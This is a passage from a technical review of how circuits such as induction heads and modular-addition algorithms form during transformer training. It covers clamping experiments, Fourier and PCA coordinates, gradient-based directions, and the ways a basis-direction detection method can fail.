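A plot of coefficients shows when each part of a circuit grows, but not which part was delaying the others. In 2024, Singh and colleagues investigated such delays by clamping, or fixing some of a network's activations throughout training while the rest of the network learns. Their networks saw two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by a third image of one of those characters. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the networks had to find the third image's label in the context.

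Without clamping, accuracy stayed at about 50% for a long time while the network divided its probability between the two labels in the context. The loss then fell suddenly as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues repeated the training with a single head active in layer 2 and supplied parts of the circuit in perfect form from the start:

| Parts supplied | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
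| Layer 1 (attending to the previous token and copying it) | a sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying the label | almost smoothly |
| Layer 1 and the match in layer 2 | smoothly |

They conclude that the sudden drop in loss comes from three interdependent parts: layer 1, the match in layer 2, and copying the label to the output. These correspond roughly to α, β and γ, but the coefficients leave out the output–value maps that the parts include. While two of the parts are still weak, improving the third barely changes the loss, which explains the plateau.

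The plateau resembles the stage when only γ has grown, because in both cases the network outputs a mixture of the labels it has seen. The mechanism may differ, though, since heads in layer 1 contributed directly to the output at this stage in Singh and colleagues' network. Copying isn't always easy to learn. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed copying but not matching, and increasing the number of different characters delayed matching but not copying. The theorem about γ, β and α can't capture the effect of more labels, because its labels are random vectors rather than tokens from a vocabulary.

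Singh and colleagues also show how curves from ordinary training can mislead. In a toy model whose output is the product of three vectors, measurements of one vector jumped suddenly during ordinary training. When they fixed the other two at their correct values, the loss fell smoothly, so the jump came from the interaction among the vectors. A sudden rise in β could also come from such an interaction.

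Basis directions would make clamping simple. One could fix α and γ at their final values, train only β, and see whether β still grows in a jump. Musat and colleagues' restricted training instead holds the unwanted coefficients at zero and lets the whole circuit grow. Clamping weights can slow learning, though. When Singh and colleagues clamped layer 1 to the trained weights of a network with a different random start, layer 2 learned more slowly than with layer 1 weights from its own start, because it had to learn which part of the residual stream layer 1 wrote to. Singh and colleagues clamped activations to avoid this problem, which occurs in ordinary networks but not in those with fixed output–value maps.

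### Circuits that share parts

In the theorem about δ, in-weights learning can only slow the induction head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied a case in which memorized knowledge also helps. They used a similar task with 12,800 classes of character, but each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the context or memorize it.

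In-context learning appeared early and later faded. In the strategy that replaced it, the network searched the context for the label it had learned for the query's class and copied that label to the output. This works only if the label is in the context, but the label can accompany any image. To tell the strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context. An induction head then outputs the label now paired with the query's class, while the later strategy outputs the one learned in training.

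They then combined layers from different points in training. When they used layer 2 and the output weights from the end of training, the network behaved much as it originally had at every point after the initial plateau. The strategy therefore changed mainly in layer 1, whose heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Layer 2 was almost the same in both strategies.

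Sharing layer 2 helped the induction head to form. On data with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve, a new network stayed on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it the final layer 2 and output weights from the earlier run. Because those weights had once been part of an induction head, the team also tried weights from a network trained only on data that an induction head can't solve. These helped only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Once the memory-based strategy had fully formed, switching to data that allowed both strategies no longer produced an induction head.

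Singh and colleagues also made in-context learning last by changing the data. In the original data, the query and its match in the context were usually different drawings of the same character. When the two were identical, matching became easier and the induction head persisted, both in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer transformer with MLPs.

Where memorized knowledge is stored may explain why its effects differ. δ bypasses attention, so it shares no attention layer with the induction head and can affect the head only by removing the errors it would learn from. The later strategy in Singh and colleagues' network needs a layer 2 that the induction head can also use.

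The coefficients would show only part of this change of strategy. In layer 1, the coefficient for the previous position should fall and the one for the same position should rise. In layer 2, the coefficient could stay the same while its meaning changed. Singh and colleagues suspect that layer 1 learns to turn each label into a typical image of its class, which layer 2 then compares with the query, but they could not verify this directly. Layer 1's output–value map would store this conversion, but Musat and colleagues keep that map fixed and have no coefficients for it. In an ordinary network, one would therefore have to examine the map separately before calling the circuit an induction head.

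## Coordinates from other solved models and from recorded training runs

Musat and colleagues' basis directions are available only for tasks that their proof covers. Researchers have found coordinates for other networks either by solving the training of a different model mathematically and using the directions that appear in the solution, or by recording a training run and computing directions from it. Both methods replace a large set of weights with a few numbers. But we can know that a direction matters to a network without knowing which computation it belongs to, so only some of these coordinates identify a circuit.

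### Modes of a deep linear network

A deep linear network has several layers with no non-linear function between them. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of one with a single hidden layer, which computes y = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the second layer changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the other.

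The coordinates come from the training data. Adding up yxᵀ over all examples gives a matrix that records how strongly each output goes with each input. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique, writes this matrix as a sum of modes:

s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links an input pattern v to an output pattern u with strength s. All the patterns have length one, and the input patterns are at right angles to one another, as are the output patterns. The amount of a mode that the network has learned is

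c = uᵀ W₂W₁ v

This is the same projection under the Frobenius inner product as for basis directions, applied to the matrix W₂W₁ and the direction uvᵀ.

Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then found an invariant manifold on which the modes don't affect one another, because each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer. If both weight matrices also contain a mode in equal amounts, its coefficient follows

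τ dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at a small value c₀ and levels off at s:

c(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/c₀)

With s = 1 and c₀ = 0.000001, the coefficient takes 5.8τ to reach 10% of its final value but only another 2.2τ to reach 90%. A mode with half the strength takes roughly twice as long. The network therefore learns the strongest associations first, and each one appears rather suddenly after a plateau.

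Small random starting weights don't lie on this manifold, so the modes compete at first. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, the formula still described the curves well. It also approximated a network with a nonlinear hidden layer reasonably well, though they expected the accuracy to depend on the problem.

A mode describes an association between a combination of inputs and a combination of outputs. It doesn't specify how the hidden layer represents that association, since rotating the hidden directions in both matrices together leaves every c unchanged. There is little to find out about a linear network beyond these associations, but in a transformer, two circuits can produce the same association through different heads.

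Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, extended this kind of analysis to attention. They considered transformers whose attention matrices are all diagonal and start very small. Under some further assumptions, they proved that training goes through a series of plateaus. From one plateau to the next, at most one key–query matrix or output–value map increases in rank, and by at most one. (The rank is the number of independent directions that a matrix uses.) They also trained vision transformers without these restrictions and found that the difference between the trained and starting weights had a low rank that grew gradually. The rank measures how many directions training has added, but not what any of them does. In the proof, the directions are the diagonal entries, so the assumption of diagonal matrices fixes them in advance.

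### Frequencies in modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers often use this task to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later.

The coordinates for this task are waves. The waves with frequency k are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), which complete k cycles as the number a runs from 0 to p − 1. A discrete Fourier transform projects a list of p weights, one for each number, onto these waves. If a network has learned to add using waves, most of its weights' squared norm is in a few frequencies.

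The usual account of the computation has three steps. The first layer represents a and b by a few frequencies. The hidden neurons combine these into waves in a + b, and the output layer gives each candidate answer c the logit

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

At the correct answer, every term equals 1. At wrong answers, the terms usually differ in size and sign, so their sum is lower. Several frequencies therefore separate the correct answer from the wrong ones more clearly than a single frequency does.

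*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) identifies the key frequencies in a trained transformer by taking a Fourier transform of the map from its MLP neurons to the logits. In the main network, five of the 56 possible frequencies stood out. Four networks trained from other random seeds also used the wave method, but the number of key frequencies varied between runs. The paper then measures how the loss changes when only the key frequencies are kept and when they are removed.

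*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) uses a stricter test. It ranks frequencies by their power in the first-layer weights, without running the network on any data, and then keeps or removes the leading ones. As a control, it does the same with randomly chosen frequencies, averaging over 20 draws per network. The control matters because removing enough frequencies of any kind would damage a network. Both kinds of network tested relied on a small set of leading frequencies, although one kind relied on more of them than the other.

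Recent theory helps explain why waves are suitable coordinates. According to *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), a Fourier transform splits the complete addition table into independent parts of exactly equal strength. The modes of a linear network usually differ in strength, which determines the order in which it learns them. When the strengths are equal, something else must determine which frequencies a network learns, presumably its random starting weights. That would explain why different runs learn different frequencies.

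*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) studies a two-layer network that squares the inputs to its hidden neurons. The theory predicts that frequencies emerge one at a time, each after a plateau. In the demonstration, p was 20 and three waves of unequal strength encoded the numbers. The neurons formed groups by frequency, as predicted, and the neurons within a group had waves with different phases.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyzes gradient flow on the complete addition table with cross-entropy loss. Each neuron starts with a single frequency at the same small size, and each frequency evolves in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others. As in the confinement theorem for attention, training does not mix the coordinates. However, starting with one frequency per neuron avoids the competition between frequencies that random weights would cause. The theory therefore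 describes how a given frequency develops but does not predict which frequencies an ordinary run will learn.

### The clock and the pizza

A complete list of frequencies does not show how the network combines them. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that both place the numbers around a circle at some frequency k. Both embed a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, so their first steps look the same in a Fourier transform.

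The clock algorithm adds the two angles and gets the point at angle w(a + b). To do this, it has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which attention can do. The logit for answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The network then has to double the angle. It can do so without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The logit becomes approximately

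|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, both 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 equal 1. The clock algorithm gives the correct answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre. For 1 and 7, which are exactly opposite, the midpoint is the centre, so the pizza algorithm gives every answer the same logit.

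Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 and compared two one-layer transformers. One had ordinary attention. In the other, they fixed the attention so that it gave every position the same weight, which removes the means of multiplication. Two measurements separate the networks:

- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm adds the two before doing anything else, so the responses are identical. In the clock algorithm they generally differ.
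- Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among inputs with the same a − b, relative to its variation over all inputs. It is near zero when a − b determines the logit, as in the pizza algorithm.

| Measurement | Constant attention (pizza) | Ordinary attention (clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
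| Accuracy with only three circles kept in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

They also kept one circle at a time in the network with constant attention and compared all its logits with the two formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance and the clock formula for about 75%. With a single circle, the network's accuracy was 32.8%. Several circles together compensate for the errors of each, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

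In the same network, a visible frequency can contribute little. Besides the three main circles, the embeddings contained three more, on which numbers that are opposite on the main circles lie next to each other. These extra circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to correct the main circles and later lost most of their importance. How much they still add is unclear, because the paper gives the accuracy of the main circles alone as 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another.

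When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Networks near the boundary may use the clock for some frequencies and the pizza for others.

Many networks used neither algorithm in its simple form. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task perfectly had embeddings that met the criterion for circles, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The criterion is strict because each main component of the embeddings has to be almost a pure wave. A network that mixes frequencies would fail it even if a Fourier transform still gave a short description.

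Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute whether the clock exists in trained networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined groups of neurons with the same frequency in the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had released. Each neuron's input is approximately one wave in a plus one wave in b. If the two waves in each neuron have the same phase, all the inputs of a group depend on two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb, which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four.

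In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, so the supposed clock network also feeds its neurons the sum used by the pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. But they looked mainly at what enters the first layer of neurons, while the original distinction rests on gradients and logits, where networks with similar inputs to that layer can still differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) takes a middle position, treating the clock and the pizza as low-level variants of one more abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates.

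The disagreement is about how the network combines the waves. Projecting the weights onto frequencies can't resolve it, because Fourier coefficients show only which quantity the weights carry. Musat and colleagues' directions also specify what an attention head does with that quantity.

### Principal components of saved checkpoints

Finding coordinates from a recorded training run requires no theory of the task. One saves the weights at regular intervals during training and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the saved weights vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. This works for any network, but the directions have no predefined meaning, unlike a coordinate such as "attend to the previous position". Each principal component is a list of thousands of numbers, and to learn what it does, one has to change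 the weights along it and observe the effect.

The components may not match the parts of a circuit either. If the three coefficients of an induction head, α, β and γ, grow in fixed proportion, the weights move along a straight line and PCA returns a single component that contains all three. If the coefficients grow at different times, PCA returns more components, but these are usually mixtures too. We therefore can't use the number of components to count the elementary actions the network has learned.

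In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) applied PCA to transformers without MLPs. Each input had 32 tokens, some of them special markers, and the network had to add the numbers that followed the markers, modulo 8 or 16. Xu trained with up to 20 random seeds per condition, saved the weights every 100 steps, and counted the components needed to explain 90% of the variance.

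Three or four directions were usually enough for each attention matrix, although each has 16,384 entries. The weights settled into these directions within the first 20–30% of training. Xu analysed the matrices separately, so a whole network may move in several times as many dimensions. Preliminary experiments with modular multiplication gave four to six directions. Adding MLPs removed the clear pattern, which limits how far the result applies to ordinary language models.

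Finding that a few components hold most of the variance is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved that this is also true of a long random walk in many dimensions. For a pure random walk, the k-th component's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k², so the first six components hold 90%. With a steady drift in one direction, even fewer would be needed to reach 90%. In the two image classifiers they examined, the variance was distributed much like that of a random walk with drift.

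Xu's control experiment compares the weights after training on two batches of data, A then B, with the weights after training on B then A. Early in training, the principal components captured 9.7 times as much of the difference as random subspaces of the same size, and late in training they captured 2.1 times as much. A related study of grokking, *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), reports ratios of about 1.8 to 2.9. The components are therefore not arbitrary. But in Xu's networks more than 92% of the difference lay outside them throughout training, and the comparison doesn't show what any component computes.

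The directions also changed from one seed to the next, although their number stayed about the same. Two runs can learn the same function with weights that look unrelated, because their hidden units are in a different order or their internal vectors are rotated. A component interpreted in one run may therefore be useless in another. Musat and colleagues avoid this problem by writing their directions in terms of the token and position embeddings and the fixed output–value maps, so that "match the current token" means the same thing in every run.

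One can instead compare quantities that don't depend on the choice of axes. In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) added delayed copies of the measurements, fitted a linear model to the path of the weights in each run, and compared the models' eigenvalues. The eigenvalues describe how fast different patterns grow, shrink or oscillate, and reordering the hidden units doesn't change them. The comparison separated narrow from wide networks, and transformers that grokked from those that didn't. It can show that two runs learned in different ways, but the eigenvalues don't identify which heads or tokens were involved.

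### Blocking a direction during training

In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the changes between successive checkpoints instead of the checkpoints themselves. This splits the changes into modes, each a fixed pattern in which many weights move together. Honarvar then ranked the modes by their estimated effect on the network's outputs.

Pythia-70M is a small language model whose developers released checkpoints from its training. The five modes with the greatest effect on its output reproduced the change in its logits with an R² of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the five modes along which the weights moved most.

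To test whether learning depends on the leading modes, Honarvar trained a small transformer on sequences such as "x a b y a", where the answer is b. After finding the modes of this run, Honarvar restarted it from the same initial weights and removed one or more modes from every gradient, so that the weights could not move along them. There were two controls. One blocked modes with similar movement but less effect on the output. The other blocked the leading modes after shuffling their entries within each weight tensor and flipping some signs. The accuracies after 7,000 steps, on sequences held out from training, were:

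| Modes blocked | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading modes | 29.8% | 21.5% | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar movement | 89.1% | 86.1% | 87.0% |
| Shuffled leading modes | 95.7% | 96.0% | 95.8% |

Without blocking, accuracy was 95.7%. Blocking a single mode reduced it to about 33%, the accuracy expected from choosing at random among the sequence's three non-repeated tokens. Blocking five modes lowered accuracy less than blocking three, so the effect doesn't simply grow with the number of modes. Training ended after 10,000 steps, so it's unclear whether the blocked networks would eventually have recovered.

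This is good evidence that the leading mode matters, but it doesn't identify a circuit. The transformer had one layer, so it could not contain the two-layer induction head and must have solved the task another way, perhaps helped by its MLP and the small number of possible sequences. The mode doesn't show this, because it spreads over all the weights. Honarvar states that the method does not assign modes to components or circuits, and that nobody has tested whether the same modes recur across runs.

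In the Pythia experiment, a reconstruction from 20 of the 50 modes reproduced the change in the logits with an R² of 0.97 but never predicted the same next token as the real model. R² can be high even when the predictions differ, because it counts all 50,304 logits and the prediction depends only on the highest. With twice as many checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, the reconstruction and the real model agreed on 64% of inputs. Using the complete updates raised this to 97%, so the discarded modes accounted for most of the remaining errors.

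### Directions from gradients

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) needs only the finished network. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) assumed that each input uses only a small part of a network's weights. If so, changing the weights an input doesn't use should leave the network's output for that input the same, and the gradient should show which weights the input does use.

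For each input, they pick another input at random and measure the distance between the network's two outputs. They compute the gradient of this distance with respect to all the weights. After doing this for many inputs, they train a set of directions so that a few of them can approximately reconstruct each gradient. To limit the computation, they use only low-rank directions.

The first test of L3D used a network that compresses five input features into two hidden values and then reconstructs them. L3D found five directions in weight space, one for each feature, and their encoding parts were almost parallel to the network's own encoding weights. Moving the weights along one direction mostly changed the corresponding output, with smaller effects on features that share hidden space with it. The reconstruction error was 19%, which the paper attributes to interference when several features are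 active together.

The directions identify circuits in this toy network, partly because each circuit only takes in one feature and outputs the same feature. In a larger network, one would have to look at the inputs that a direction affects and guess what they have in common. L3D also has no direct counterpart to a coefficient such as α, because the gradient measures how outputs respond to a small change in the weights, not how much of a direction the weights already contain. Moving far enough along a direction switched the computation off in the toy network, but Chrisman and colleagues warn that this is less straightforward when the loss has a more complicated shape.

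### Directions from activations

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for directions in a network's activations rather than in its weights. The activations must vary along these directions, and the outputs relevant to the task must respond to that variation. Together, the directions form an algorithmic core. Schiffman then tests whether the core is sufficient and necessary for the task.

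Three one-layer transformers learned to predict a random process with four states. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and the three-dimensional cores found in their 64-dimensional activations lay nearly at right angles to one another. But all three cores passed both tests, and their coordinates carried almost the same information, with correlations near 0.99. Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the next position in the core from the current one. Across runs, its nontrivial eigenvalues matched those of the process that generated the data.

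In modular addition, the fitted matrices can be partly labeled from their own eigenvalues. Schiffman trained transformers with p = 53 and fitted a matrix that describes what happens in the core when the sum increases by one. At the time of grokking, its eigenvalues moved onto the unit circle, so the matrix rotates the activations. The angle of each rotation gives a frequency. The method therefore recovered the waves without being set up to find them, but the frequencies alone would not show whether the model uses the clock or the pizza algorithm.

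With continued weight decay, the cores also grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions after the networks had learned the task, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Turning off weight decay after grokking kept the cores compact. Weight decay pushes weights towards zero by penalizing the sum of their squares, and spreading the task over more frequencies lowers that sum. If n equally useful frequencies share the task, each needs only 1/n of the strength, so the sum of squares falls to 1/n of what one frequency alone would need. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, but breaking the network required removing more of them. A test that deletes one frequency at a time could therefore make every frequency look unnecessary.

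Schiffman also applied the method to six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. To study subject-verb agreement, Schiffman defined the relevant output as the combined logits of "are" and "were" minus those of "is" and "was". In every model, the core for this output was one-dimensional. Removing it damaged agreement, and reversing it made the models prefer plural verbs after singular subjects and singular verbs after plural ones.

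Here the label came from the choice of output. Schiffman looked for a direction that affects grammatical number and showed by intervention that it does. We can use the direction to locate and change this information in a model, but learning which heads identify the subject and how they pass its number to the verb would still require tracing the circuit through the earlier layers.

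## Where the detection fails

Unlike a principal component, a basis direction has a meaning before anyone looks at the trained weights, but that meaning depends on assumptions about the task and the network. If an assumption is wrong, the projection still gives a coefficient for every direction, and the coefficients look no different. One has to look for signs of the error in the off-manifold remainder or in the network's performance after projection.

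### A relation missing from the list

Writing down the partner map C requires knowing which tokens are partners. This is easy in a synthetic task, where the researcher chose the pairs. Musat and colleagues' recipe for other relations, which uses one matrix for each class of token pairs, also requires the relation as input, so it can't be used to discover the relation.

Suppose a head makes each country attend to its capital but not the reverse, and the researcher has assumed that the pairs have no direction. With k pairs, the head's matrix has k ones and C has 2k, so the coefficient of C is 0.5 and half of the squared norm is left in the remainder. The projected head would also make capitals attend to countries, which the trained head does not do.

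A similar error occurs when a head scores pairs unequally. If a head gives a score of 4 to half of the pairs and 0 to the others, the coefficient of C is 2, and the projected head gives every pair the same score. The remainder again contains half of the squared norm. The proof requires pairs to be interchangeable, but pairs in natural text differ in frequency.

In both examples, the remainder's non-zero entries are exactly where C has its ones, a pattern that leftover random weights would not show. It therefore helps to print the remainder as a table of tokens against tokens. Once the pattern is recognizable, one can split C into several matrices and project again. One can also check the result by running the network on its projected weights, where a drop in accuracy means that the remainder contains something the network needs.

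Some relations leave too little symmetry for this remedy. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Its activations came to represent the number of characters in a line as ordered positions along a one-dimensional curve. The relations "same" and "partner" can't express that one count is slightly more than another. Adding the relation "comes just before" doesn't help either, because the only renaming that preserves it on a list with two ends is the one that changes nothing. For 100 counts, the recipe would therefore return 10,000 matrices, one for each entry.

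The position directions require position vectors in the residual stream. Many current language models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each attention layer and add nothing to the residual stream. In these models, the matrices for "same position" and "one position back" have no position vectors to act on. A basis for such a model would need directions that include the rotation.

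### Weights that start away from the manifold

The confinement theorem doesn't guarantee that randomly initialized weights ever reach the manifold, so part of the random initialization can remain outside it after training. Where the gradient is zero, only weight decay can shrink the starting weights. Muşat and colleagues trained the small network they later read by hand for 300 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.01. At these settings, weight decay shrinks a weight by only 0.3% over the whole run. Nearly all of the random initialization could therefore remain, which fits the noise in their plots. After 50,000 steps at the same settings, about 61% of it would remain.

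The part of the weights that the projection leaves out does little harm if its size stays constant during training and the network keeps its accuracy after projection. Growth in this remainder is more worrying, because the network may be learning something the coordinates don't capture. Distinguishing the two cases requires tracking the remainder's absolute size as well as its share of the weights, starting before the first training step.

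Sampling noise also moves the weights off the manifold. In plain gradient descent, these movements average to zero at any given setting of the weights, and a batch four times as large halves their typical size.

Adam can leave the manifold even with the exact population gradient. Suppose two partner tokens have the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). In these coordinates, C has the rows (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, −0.96). If the gradient is −C, plain gradient descent adds a multiple of C. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same distance regardless of its gradient's size, so it adds a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). About 23% of the squared norm of that step lies outside the span of I and C.

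With the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), C has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and Adam's first step is a multiple of C. Each weight now belongs to a single pair of tokens, so weights that the symmetry treats alike have the same gradients throughout training, and Adam gives them the same steps. Giving each token its own coordinate axis therefore avoids the problem for token directions. Plain gradient descent also avoids it, even with momentum, because momentum only adds up earlier gradients.

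Another option is to start training closer to the manifold. The 2025 theorem assumes that all weights start at zero, which Muşat and colleagues describe as a reasonable approximation to small random weights. One drawback is that the transition to accurate line breaks came later when Chaudhari reduced the scale of the starting weights.

To make experiments faster, Musat and colleagues suggest projecting the weights back onto the manifold after every training step. This guarantees a remainder of zero, but doesn't show what an unrestricted network would have learned.

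### More heads than the residual stream can hold

Because every head needs its own part of the residual stream, L layers with H heads each multiply the base dimension by (1 + H)ᴸ. (The paper gives the growth as Hᴸ, which would mean no growth at all for a single head. The widths of its own networks follow the formula with 1 + H.)

| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Width needed for a base of 32 | Actual width |
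|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 2 | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| Network with three possible induction heads | 3 | 1 | 256 | 256 |
| Two-hop networks A and B | 5 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 12 | about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ | 768 |

For GPT-2 Small, the factor is 13¹², or about 2 × 10¹³. A base of 32 is also far too small for its 50,257-token vocabulary.

Musat and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that large random projections write into nearly orthogonal subspaces. This is true of single vectors, since two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, but subspaces use up the available dimensions much faster. Each head in GPT-2 Small can write to 64 dimensions, so the 12 heads of the first layer are enough to fill all 768. All 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions to write to fully orthogonal subspaces.

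When the write spaces of earlier heads overlap, a later head that reads what one of them wrote also picks up what the others wrote. The basis directions also overlap, which makes their coefficients less reliable. If two unit basis directions have an inner product of 0.9, noise in the weights causes errors in their coefficients about 2.3 times as large as if they were orthogonal. With an inner product of 0.99, the errors are about seven times as large.

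In GPT-2 Small, the coefficients stop being unique by layer 4. At that layer, the query and key sides each have 13³ = 2,197 possible sources, which gives 19 million directions for each head's key–query matrix. The matrix has only 589,824 entries, so infinitely many combinations of directions give the same weights.

A projection also can't separate "same token" from "same position" if the 50,257 token embeddings span all 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The identity on token vectors is then the identity on the whole stream, including the position vectors.

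A singular or nearly singular Gram matrix is a sign of these problems. Another check is to add a little noise to the weights and see whether the coefficients change a lot.

Leaving out long chains of heads partly solves this problem. If each side may use at most one earlier head, a key–query matrix in layer 12 has 70,756 directions, which is fewer than its number of entries, but many of them would still overlap. Another option is to find a promising pair of heads with a different method, such as ACDC, and then fit only the 16 directions that describe how the second head can use the first. The method would then no longer search for circuits, but it could still give a formula for what a known head compares.

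### Maps and factors that training changes

In an ordinary transformer, training also changes the output–value maps. The basis directions for layer 2 depend on V₁, the layer 1 map, so they change as V₁ does. Coefficients computed with the final V₁ can describe the trained network, but the theorem doesn't cover how training produced it. Musat and colleagues sketch an extension that requires every learned matrix to connect tokens only with tokens and positions only with positions.

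Even in a finished network, a learned map can make the coefficients misleading. The paper defines the basis using the pseudo-inverse V₁⁺ to read what layer 1 wrote, but its proof uses the transpose V₁ᵀ. The two are equal for the fixed maps in the theorem, which preserve lengths and angles.

Suppose instead that layer 1 copies half of the tokens at full strength and the other half at a tenth of that. The pseudo-inverse V₁⁺ multiplies the weak copies by ten to restore them. But gradient descent builds the key side of a layer-2 head from the vectors the head reads, so the result tends to resemble V₁ᵀ. If the trained matrix is exactly I V₁ᵀ, its coefficient along I V₁⁺ is only 0.02, and 96% of its squared norm is in the remainder. Its coefficient along I V₁ᵀ is 1, with no remainder. It therefore makes sense to compute both coefficients and to distrust them when they disagree.

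The theorem also treats the key–query matrix W = QᵀK as a single trainable matrix, whereas ordinary training changes Q and K separately. If G is the gradient for W and η is the learning rate, one small step changes W by approximately

−η (QᵀQ G + G KᵀK)

In the cases described here, the step stays on the manifold when QᵀQ and KᵀK are combinations of basis directions. Random starting matrices don't have this property, so the step can leave the manifold even when G lies on it.

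The size of the heads also affects detection. A head in GPT-2 Small compares vectors in 64 dimensions, so its key–query matrix has a rank of at most 64, while the identity on the residual stream has a rank of 768. A head that matches identical vectors as well as 64 dimensions allow has only 64/768, or 8.3%, of its squared norm along the identity. The other 91.7% would count as off-manifold, although the head may work well. For random embeddings, one can scale such a head so that a token scores about 8 with itself and typically between −1 and 1 with another token.

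If a head's rank keeps its projection from reaching 100%, the projection should be compared with the largest share that the rank allows. Scoring actual token vectors also helps, because it shows whether the head distinguishes between tokens.

The best evidence that detection can still work under these complications comes from a small network that Muşat and colleagues inspected by hand. The expected stripes appeared even with learned maps and separate factors. However, the network's heads were as wide as its residual stream, most of which stayed unused, which leaves small heads and a crowded residual stream untested.

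### Embeddings that should add up to zero

The fourth assumption of the 2026 theorem can't hold, because it requires the embeddings of the common tokens to be orthogonal and to sum to zero. If e₁, …, eₙ are orthogonal and s is their sum, then |s|² = |e₁|² + … + |eₙ|², which is greater than zero. Subtracting the mean from 16 orthogonal vectors of equal length makes their sum zero, but the cosine between any two of them becomes −1/15.

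If we keep the assumption that the common embeddings are orthogonal, the gradient can contain the uniform matrix J, in an amount that depends on the other assumptions. When the common embeddings also have length one, each has an inner product of 1 with s. Rare tokens have the same mean and second moment as the common ones, so their inner product with s has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1. The variance is therefore zero, so every rare token also has an inner product of 1 with s.

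This means that J adds the same amount to every score. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change a softmax, so the loss has no slope along J. A gradient G = aI + bC + cJ must then be orthogonal to J, which gives

c = −(a + b)/n

The repair is to replace I with I − J/n and C with C − J/n. The manifold is then exactly invariant with the same number of directions, provided that permitted renamings leave the distribution of rare embeddings unchanged. (Matching the mean and second moment alone doesn't ensure this, but a Gaussian distribution with those moments satisfies it.)

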